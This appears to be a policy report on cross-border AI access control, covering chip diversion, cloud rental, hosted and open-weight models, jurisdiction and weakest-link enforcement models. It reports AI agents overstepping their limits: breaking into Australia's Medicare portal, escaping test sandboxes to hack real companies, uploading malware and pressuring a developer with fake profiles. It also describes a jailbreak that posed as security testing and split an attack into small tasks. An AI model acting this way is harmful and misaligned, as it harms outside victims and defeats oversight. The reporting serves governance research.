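# How AI access risks cross borders, and how states can be made to enforce access rules on companies

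## Who controls access to AI, and which state can give them orders

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips. A handful of companies design these chips, others install them in data centres, and others use them to train AI models and sell the use of those models over the internet. Access to AI is the practical ability to use the chips, rented computing power, a model that its maker runs for customers, or the files of a model that anyone can download. Companies make nearly all individual decisions about access. Governments constrain these decisions with access rules, which set who may have access, to what and on which conditions. Companies also write their own access rules.

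Much of this business crosses borders. A company headquartered in one country can rent out machines in a second country to a user in a third, who may break into a hospital's computers in a fourth. Only some of these countries have the legal power to tell the company whom to refuse, and the hospital's country may not be one of them.

### Four kinds of access

AI chips do the arithmetic for training a model (adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data) and for running it afterwards. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, chooses whom to sell to, as do the server makers and distributors between it and the final buyer. These companies lose most of that control once the chips are delivered. According to *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chips have no mechanism for switching them off remotely and should not have one. A chip therefore keeps working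 after it is diverted, meaning passed from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one.

After a sale, a chip seller can still check where its chips are and refuse further orders. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia promised to make some overseas cloud providers run software that verifies which chips they have and where, and to check customer sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks a legal duty. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the bill would still not let anyone disable a diverted chip. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, plans a stricter one for next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, which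 would in effect let a government take back a chip after it was sold.

Renting is different because the chips stay with the provider. The customer sends its work over a network, which is called remote access, and pays for the time. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that this makes providers natural intermediaries between governments and AI developers, since they can keep records, verify who their customers are and cut them off. Providers already hold billing data and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from ordinary use and to measure its size. To learn what data the customer is training on, the provider would need to look at the customer's own code and files. A provider can stop a rental at any time, but the customer can keep the files of any model it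 has already finished training.

AI companies have the most control over models they host. Customers send requests to machines the company controls, and the company can refuse any of them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a letter that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. He ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all customers, which avoided the difficulties of a nationality test. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days.

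A government order to a developer could not end access to a model with open weights. Weights are the internal numbers set by training, and anyone who has the file can run the model without asking its developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, once a developer releases the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone can download, modify and share them. The developer controls only whether to publish them. It can train the model beforehand to refuse dangerous requests, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such safeguards as relatively easy to remove, and the risks as spreading internationally.

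Closed and open-weight models are also close in ability. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, cutting off a dangerous user's access to a hosted model does little more than delay them by some months. The use of very large open models can still be restricted to some extent, because running one takes many chips or a cloud account, which the provider can close. Small models can be run without either, so this restriction doesn't work for them.

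### On what grounds a state may regulate a company

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules, and two grounds for it, territory and nationality, are almost undisputed. Under the first, a state may regulate people, buildings and goods inside its borders, so the country where a data centre stands, its host state, can inspect it regardless of who owns it. Under the second, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so a company is also subject to its home state, the country where it is headquartered or incorporated. An American cloud company with a data centre in Germany therefore has to follow both German and American rules.

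*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how often such claims overlap. It catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which served as a stand-in for computing power. Among projects reported as having AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. The figures are rough because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 and no operator could be found for projects worth 36% of the total. Still, a data centre that a government builds at home to escape foreign law may be subject to that law if a foreign company operates it. Richardson and colleagues caution that whether a legal claim becomes real control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

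Rules that regulate foreign companies abroad because of the goods they handle are called extraterritorial, and they have been disputed for decades. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended American export rules on oil and gas equipment to obstruct a Soviet pipeline from Siberia. Foreign companies then needed American permission to re-export American-made equipment, and in many cases to sell the Soviet Union their own products if these derived from American technical data. Foreign subsidiaries of American firms needed permission even for goods with no American content.

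The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) rejected U.S. jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries and exported goods. The *Comments* held that a company has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated and has its registered office, so a French subsidiary of an American firm is French. They also said that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", and that a state cannot regulate each new owner of a machine as it is resold around the world. They acknowledged two other grounds for jurisdiction but said neither was generally accepted. The protective principle covers certain acts abroad that threaten a state's security, and the effects doctrine covers conduct abroad that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects at home.

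This was a brief by one side in a trade quarrel, and parts of it would be harder to argue now. The Communities could wave away the protective principle because Washington had issued the pipeline rules under its foreign policy powers and had not invoked national security. American chip controls invoke national security expressly. As for effects, Richardson and colleagues cite the current American restatement of the law, which folds substantial effects into the ordinary territorial ground. (American lawyers wrote that restatement, so it settles little for anyone else.)

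Under a rule that the US Commerce Department kept in force in November 2026, certain advanced chips made abroad remain subject to American control even after a foreign manufacturer builds them into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department also classifies customers by where their ultimate parent is headquartered rather than where they are incorporated. A firm registered in Singapore with a parent in Beijing is therefore a Chinese customer under the American rule, though it is Singaporean under the European test of 1982.

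Foreign companies often obey such rules whatever they think of the law. The European Communities complained that their firms had to comply or risk losing export privileges in the United States. The same pressure works today on anyone who needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips, but it has very little effect on someone who has already downloaded a model.

### From international rule to state to company to user

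Jurisdiction determines which states may give a company orders, but it doesn't oblige them to do so. That obligation would normally come from international law, which mostly binds states and leaves private companies to national law. If governments agreed by treaty to keep a certain class of model away from terrorist groups, each government would have to pass and enforce a law for its companies, and each company would have to identify and refuse the prohibited customers. This can fail at any step. A government might sign the treaty but pass no law, or pass a law but hire no inspectors, and a company under a strict law might not know who is behind an account.

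When a user causes harm abroad, the law separates what a state did from what it failed to stop. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, dealt with this in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and, under Article 8 of the Commission's text, for those of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The law could in theory treat everything a country's citizens and companies do as an act of that country, but it does not, partly out of respect for people who act on their own account.

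A state can be separately responsible for neglect. The Commission's example is the Tellini case of 1923, in which gunmen on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the Greek-Albanian border. The League of Nations put the legal questions to a panel of jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue and punish the criminal. The duty to take such measures is now called due diligence, and how far it applies to the sale of AI is unsettled.

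A case mentioned by RUSI shows the difference between a state's responsibility for its own acts and its responsibility for failing to supervise a company. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group in late 2025 used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. If Chinese officials instructed, directed or controlled the group, the operation was China's own act. Sponsorship alone doesn't establish this, and how much control is enough was a central question in Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice over the contra rebels. Nobody would claim that the home state of the model's maker attacked the targets. A victim state could ask only whether that state had taken reasonable steps to make the company monitor its customers.

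### One chip, four countries

A chip designed in the United States can be installed in a Malaysian data centre and run by a Singapore company that rents it to a firm whose parent has its headquarters in China. An ongoing investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, concerns a similar arrangement. Between June 2024 and June 2025, its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology barred from export to China, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. American investigators suspect that chips or computing power reached Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the authorities had disclosed no charges against it when Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* appeared in November 2026.

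The United States has its strongest claim to control access at the point of sale, because the seller is American. It needs to know where the chip will end up and who is behind the buyer, and company registers may not help much. For example, the Singapore company Megaspeed is wholly owned by another Singapore company, Swiftdata, which dates from October 2023 and has the same two listed officers, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in one year.

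Malaysia could also act when the chip arrives, but CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* explains that the country requires no import permit for AI chips. Singapore can act if it learns that someone has misstated the destination of cargo passing through its port. Its police are investigating whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared.

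Once a chip is in a Malaysian data centre, Malaysia has the strongest claim to regulate it. Since July 2025, exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country has required a permit. To enforce this, officials have to know which chips came in and whether they are still there. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said his ministry had received no evidence of a breach and would assess any credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry was working through the question with customs. Malaysia also intends to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use can help reveal missing chips, since they draw no electricity at the site.

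The United States cannot send inspectors into either country on its own authority. In June 2025 its officials checked Megaspeed together with Singapore's police. The United States did have direct power over Nvidia. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

Singapore is the operator's home state and could forbid it to rent to certain customers anywhere in the world. It has chosen not to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and instead prosecutes breaches of its own law. In an unrelated case, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports 41 charges over the purchase of 917 servers. The prosecutors must show that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to crime by the seller, not that a chip reached China. If a Malaysian subsidiary signs the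 rental contracts, Singapore's authority is mainly over the parent company.

Hardware checks stop being useful when chips are rented remotely. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the Malaysian permit, as the ministry describes it, applies to chips that leave. An inspector could count every server, find none missing, and still not know that a Chinese-owned customer was using all of them from abroad. To act, Malaysia or Singapore would need its own rule on renting chips and the results of the operator's know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips.

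China is the home state of the tenant's parent company, so it could give that company orders. Richardson and colleagues note that China already compels its companies to hand over data wherever they store it. It could probably find out who controls the tenant more easily than anyone else could, but it has no obvious reason to help enforce a restriction on Chinese firms.

That leaves the United States, which since 19 November 2026 has required a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such tenants. The supplier must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the supplier is treated as knowing that they are such tenants, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Even a full list of owners may not be enough, because the Commerce Department also counts a customer that has no Chinese owner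 but is training a model for a Chinese company. The department's authority over renting is also open to doubt within the United States. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would grant this authority, and Nvidia now says it supports writing it into federal law.

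## How weak control of access in one country harms people in another

A spillover is harm to people in one country caused by how another country governs access. Access to finished models has already caused harm abroad. By contrast, the harm governments fear from diverted chips depends on what a forbidden buyer later does with them, and it may never happen.

Harm can cross borders in several ways. A customer can use a hosted model to attack foreign targets. A company can lose control of its own AI system, which then breaks into computers abroad. People in any country can misuse a model with open weights, and a foreign firm can use paid accounts to copy a hosted model's abilities into its own model. AI companies have described the hacking cases with dates and numbers. The evidence on open weights and copying is thinner and more disputed.

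### Customers who attack foreign targets

In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked about thirty organisations using accounts on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can run commands as well as write code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the initial targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but did not name the victims or their countries, so some may have been in the United States, where Anthropic is based.

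Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests like these. The operators got around the training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing a client's defences. They had also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs. Scanning a network or checking whether a password works is routine work for a security consultant, and Claude received the jobs without the plan that connected them. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided what to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

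Anthropic's monitoring detected the group in mid-September 2025 because its activity was so persistent, but by then some of the break-ins had succeeded. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

A stricter know-your-customer check would have tested the lie the operators relied on. Before a model helps with security testing, the provider could confirm that the firm exists and that its client has agreed to the test. This would inconvenience honest consultants, and a state intelligence service could probably still pass the check by setting up a real firm or taking one over. A legal duty to monitor customers would have required roughly what Anthropic did voluntarily. But Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude. If a group spread its jobs across several providers, each would see only part of the operation,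 so a monitoring rule would work better if providers also had to share what they found.

It is harder to say how much access to the model helped the group. The group was well funded and professionally run, and it relied overwhelmingly on security-testing tools that anyone can download. Most of its own programming connected these tools to the model. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. The evidence is consistent with the model saving the group a lot of labour, but it does not show that the group did something it could not have done by hand. Showing that would require a comparison with similar operations carried out without the model, which Anthropic does not provide.

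Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks of this size, but it is projecting from one case with a skilled attacker. The projection may still be right, since Claude's unreliability was a limit of 2025 models and models have improved quickly since. Anthropic has interests on both sides, because the case embarrassed the company, but the company also argues that defenders need Claude to keep up.

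Defenders also benefit from access to AI. In October 2026 security researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language, and Australia took down several government websites to repair them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. But Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, sees the balance shifting towards attackers. He said the time between the detection of a weakness and its first exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours with the arrival of AI, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years.

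### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

Customer checks do nothing when the company itself is the user. Companies constantly run their own models, often as agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, with little human involvement. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

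The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the model had found a way to make the server follow its instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or deleted anything.

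The direct harm was small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it minor. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the non-public material consisted of items such as aggregate statistics and internal file names. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* reported in September that three other Australian systems may also have been affected, but this was unconfirmed.

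Albanese was angrier about the delay. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident nearly eight weeks after it happened, having found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Australia, which it attributed to validating and investigating the facts. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox meant for tips about security weaknesses. Staff at the agency opened the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. Australia had not noticed the intrusion on its own, and Albanese said the investigation would also look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

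No rule required OpenAI to tell Australia about the incident. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report. Such a duty would have shortened the four weeks between discovery and notice, but not the eight weeks in which OpenAI did not know about the break-in, and it would not have stopped it. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to watch the test as it ran, keep its ordinary safeguards on or limit the agent to approved websites. A rule requiring these steps would govern what a company does with its own model before the model has any customers, which rules on sales don't cover.

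Criminal law was not much help either. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. Head Topics later said the agent had broken no current law. The federal police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The law is hard to apply because a person who asks an agent for spending statistics has not asked it to break into a computer system.

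In November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations, and it plans to put the main changes to parliament in 2027. According to Information Age, a new regulator could fine AI companies that fail to report cyber incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. One recommendation is a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Australia can punish an intrusion into a server within its borders, but its inspectors cannot check the precautions that matter, which are taken inside an American company.

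Besides the Medicare breach, another case abroad involved a dormant German wiki. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken it over in the spring and that the company had known and kept quiet. OpenAI answered that the episode was not a security incident, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by its models. In October the company disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical and had not discovered or disclosed them until months afterwards, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

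It is odd to ask how much the model added in these cases. One can ask whether the espionage group would have managed without Claude. But nobody at OpenAI wanted to enter the Medicare portal, so that attack would not have happened without the agent. Any hacker could have found the weakness in the portal, though none is known to have used it.

### Break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a new model, companies test how well it can hack, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. In one common exercise, called capture the flag, the tester hides secret text on a machine and tells the model to break in and fetch it. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, ran such tests for several American AI developers. The instructions said that the models had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

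In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In the first incident, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, a different model uploaded malicious software to a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the library removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further in. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three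 organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Google's Gemini had done something similar in May. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that it got into three websites, one by guessing passwords and the others with credentials it found in a public repository, and then stopped. Meta disclosed a break-in by its model Muse Spark 1.1, and OpenAI disclosed one too. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that a person familiar with the OpenAI case traced it to the same Irregular test that had gone wrong with Anthropic's models. One contractor's mistake had thus exposed outsiders to the models of four companies.

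The companies have not said where the victims are, so it is unproven that the harm crossed a border. The tests did, because American developers gave an Israeli contractor access to models without the safeguards on their public versions. An access rule could have required the contractor to prove that its test machines were cut off from the internet before it received such a model. Israel could have imposed this rule on the contractor, or the United States on the developers.

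Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. In July it mainly blamed the faulty set-up, but by September it had found a fourth break-in, from January, and had concluded that its models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. When it replayed the software-library episode with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence became unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

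Isolation can also fail. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a supposedly sealed test environment through a previously unknown weakness, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected it only after others had contained it and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026).

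Governments that test models can make the same kind of mistake. In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of Anthropic's models submitted malicious code to a public software project and created online profiles to pressure the developer in charge into accepting it. He refused, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August about a test that had begun on 25 July. That warning came much faster than the one Australia got, and it seems no law was needed to produce it.

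Anthropic's models showed modest technical skill, getting in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, which human intruders exploit all the time. The documented damage consists of some stolen credentials, exposed data and deleted records, plus the cost of cleaning up. The projected harm is larger, because one model can try thousands of targets in a single run and newer models are better hackers. Criminal law deters people who fear being caught, but no person chose the victims in these incidents.

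### Misuse of open weights after release

In the hacking cases, a company could close an account or stop a test, but a developer can do neither once it has released a model's weights. The developer and its home state decide on the release once, based on what they know at the time. Users then go on discovering what the model can do for years, and they can retrain it on new data or connect it to better tools. After the espionage case, Anthropic improved its detection systems, and every later user of Claude was subject to them. A developer of open weights can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

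Releasing a model's weights also leaves the developer without a record of misuse. Anthropic could count the targets in 2025 because the group's requests passed through its machines. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the victims might have seen ordinary break-ins, and nobody would have known that a model was involved. Public records therefore probably undercount the harm from open weights, though nobody can say by how much.

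The clearest documented harm is AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found almost 3,000 AI-made images on a single dark-web forum that were criminal under UK law. The offenders mainly used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the London company Stability AI had released openly the year before. Some of the images showed real children who had been abused years earlier. The charity noted that offenders could make the images offline, with no chance of detection. Checking the finished model before release might have helped, as might keeping sexual images and photographs of children out of the same training data. A rule made after 2022 could limit later models and punish offenders, but it could not take back the copies of the model that people already had.

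A second case shows how little a licence can do. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called the work unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. Meta also argued, fairly, that one outdated model hardly mattered given how much China was investing in AI. The researchers broke Meta's terms, but nobody has shown that the tool harmed anyone or that they could not have built it from another model.

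AI can harm people in another country without anyone intending it. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and gives its patients wrong advice. The patients would most obviously sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether they could also claim against the American developer. Tran contrasts such supply chains with a smaller, real case in which ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The mayor at least knew which company ran the system, and he considered suing OpenAI, but the claim never went ahead.

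Any rule to prevent such harm has to take effect before a model's weights are released, most obviously by requiring a test for dangerous abilities. Governments have done little of this. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting, and the same was true of the indicator that covers open-source models. That indicator also includes data governance and supply-chain security, so it is only a rough measure of how countries treat open weights.

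Irreversibility matters most for the gravest projected harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, but these harms are also the least certain. Tran notes that experts dispute how likely catastrophic harm is and how it would come about. A test before release might block a model that would have done no unusual damage. Those who would lose out include hospitals, universities and small companies abroad that want a model no foreign government can switch off. The extra danger from a release also depends on what people can already download, so withholding a model protects very little if a comparable one is already available.

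### Copying a model through paid access

A customer can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without stealing its files. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when the strong model belongs to a competitor whose terms of service forbid the practice.

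In this case, the harm falls first on the country that granted the access. The company that paid for the original research loses part of its lead, and its home state loses some of the advantage that its chip controls were supposed to protect. Other people may be harmed later, because the copy can gain the original model's abilities without its refusals. Refusing is a separate behavior that the copier doesn't need to reproduce. If the copier then publishes the weights, no one can take the copy back.

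In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had used OpenAI's models in this way. DeepSeek said later that year that it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, although its training data included web pages with text written by OpenAI's models. Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had sent Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company had a commercial and political interest in making the accusation.

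If these figures are right, the copying is hard to catch because it was spread so thinly. Sixteen million requests over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary use. The provider can see the pattern only by linking the accounts through payment details, timing or similar questions. A know-your-customer check on each account would make them easier to link and false identities more expensive. A cap on requests per account would mostly force the copier to open more accounts.

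The figures also don't measure how much the copiers gained. A developer still needs chips, data and skilled staff to use the answers, and the three companies had strong research teams of their own. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the copier can do. The original developer's home state has only the accounts it can see as evidence, and the copier's home state, which could demand the training records, benefits from the copying.

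## Why one lax country can cancel the efforts of the others

Lax controls on AI access in one country can harm another country whose own controls are careful. How much harm they do depends on how the countries' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that protection can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) illustrates these cases with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on the total work put into it, every builder's effort counts. If attackers can climb wherever they like, only the lowest stretch matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

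### How efforts combine for each kind of access

The risk of accidents such as the Medicare break-in depends on the sum of all developers' efforts. Nobody in that case was looking for a country with weak rules. Each developer that tests agents carelessly adds some risk, and a careful developer elsewhere still lowers the total.

Deliberate misuse is different because the user can choose where to get a model. Open weights come closest to letting one lax country cancel the efforts of the others, since a single release there is enough to give everyone the file. With hosted models, a customer whom one provider refuses needs only one other provider with looser checks, provided its model is good enough for the job.

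How easily customers can avoid one country's rules by renting computing power in another depends on the size of the job. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that customers can rent from, in 39 countries. Thirty of these countries offered GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. The paper also cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries. Customers can therefore run a small job in whichever of some thirty countries has the laxest rules, but they have few places to do a very large training run.

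How much one lax country matters for chip controls depends on how many chips the buyer needs. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so every smuggling route adds to the buyer's supply, and closing one reduces that supply even if another stays open. One network mentioned by Gomes, since broken up by the US Department of Justice, smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is a lot for one network but very little compared with what the biggest AI companies buy. A buyer who wants only a few servers can get all of them through the route with the weakest controls.

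The largest effort matters most for protective tools, because everyone could use a tool once somebody had found it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives the example of methods for proving that software behaves as intended. A reliable way to locate a chip or link a copier's many accounts would be similar. But the paper warns that countries may keep such tools private to stay ahead of others.

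### Twenty countries and one leak

Suppose, for illustration, that each of twenty countries has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious leak, in which a dangerous user gets access there. The chance that none has a leak in a given year is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18%.

If one country relaxes its controls and its chance rises to 10%, the total becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 26%. To get back to 18%, the other nineteen must each halve their own chance to about 0.5%. This may be expensive, because they have probably taken the cheapest precautions already. If the lax country's chance rises above 18%, the others cannot bring the total back to 18% even with perfect controls.

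In this version, the nineteen careful countries still accomplish something, because the total risk is roughly the sum of each country's risk. That changes if users can move. Suppose the original 1% chances came from twenty groups, each trying to get access in its own country. If all twenty try in the lax country instead, each has a 10% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, however strict the other nineteen countries are.

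| Situation | Yearly chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| All twenty countries at 1% | 18% |
| One at 10%, nineteen at 1% | 26% |
| One at 10%, nineteen at 0.5% | 18% |
| One at 10%, nineteen at zero | 10% |
| One at 10%, nineteen at 1%, and five foreign groups move to the lax one | 54% |
| One at 10%, and all groups go there | 88% |

The last row is an extreme case. Moving can require a front company, a foreign bank account or a smuggler, and some groups won't manage it. Countries can also make the same mistake, such as using the same faulty software to screen customers, so their chances of a leak can depend on one another. If each country's chance is still 1%, this makes years with at least one leak rarer, but years with leaks in several countries more common.

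### When it pays a state to enforce

A state that considers only its own interest will enforce an access rule if

s × H > c + b.

H is the worldwide harm that a state's enforcement prevents in an average year, and s is the share of that harm that would have fallen on the state itself. The cost of inspectors, checks and delays is c, and the profit that the state's companies lose to foreign rivals is b.

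Suppose that a state's enforcement would avoid $1 billion of harm a year, of which 5%, or $50 million, would have fallen on that state. Enforcement costs $20 million, so the state enforces. If its companies would also lose $60 million in profit to foreign rivals, the total cost is $80 million and the state does not enforce. But the $60 million mostly moves from one country's companies to another's, so the world as a whole would pay only about $20 million to avoid $1 billion of harm.

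A lax neighbour makes this worse by reducing H. In the twenty-country example with independent risks, each careful country's precautions avoid only about 9% less harm than before. But if every refused customer can go to the neighbour, H falls to zero, while c and b stay the same. A careful government then has no selfish reason to keep enforcing, even if it bears a large share of the harm.

Hirshleifer was more optimistic about the weakest-link case. He showed that too little effort is a milder problem there than when efforts add up, because a builder who neglects his own stretch of wall can't rely on anyone else to make up for it. He also found that the problem is worst when only the largest effort counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, strongly confirmed this pattern in laboratory experiments.

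This optimism does not apply well to AI access. In Varian's model, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of safety for everyone. If costs differ, adding participants makes the system less safe, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom precautions are very expensive. The model also leaves out any reward for being lax, but a country with loose access rules can collect fees from customers whom other countries have refused.

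Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that domestic opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and thought the pressure might grow as AI improved. Blomquist and colleagues describe a military version of this pressure, in which a state holds back spending on safety because it fears rivals will spend the same resources on offensive AI.

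A country's effort also depends on what it expects others to do. Varian's weakest-link model has a range of stable outcomes, including one in which nobody makes any effort, because no one gains from doing more than the participant who does least. If participants in the model act in turn and can see what the others have done, they reach the safest of these outcomes. This is a reason for a large state to go first and let others inspect its controls. It doesn't help with a country that gains more from lax rules than it would lose from a leak.

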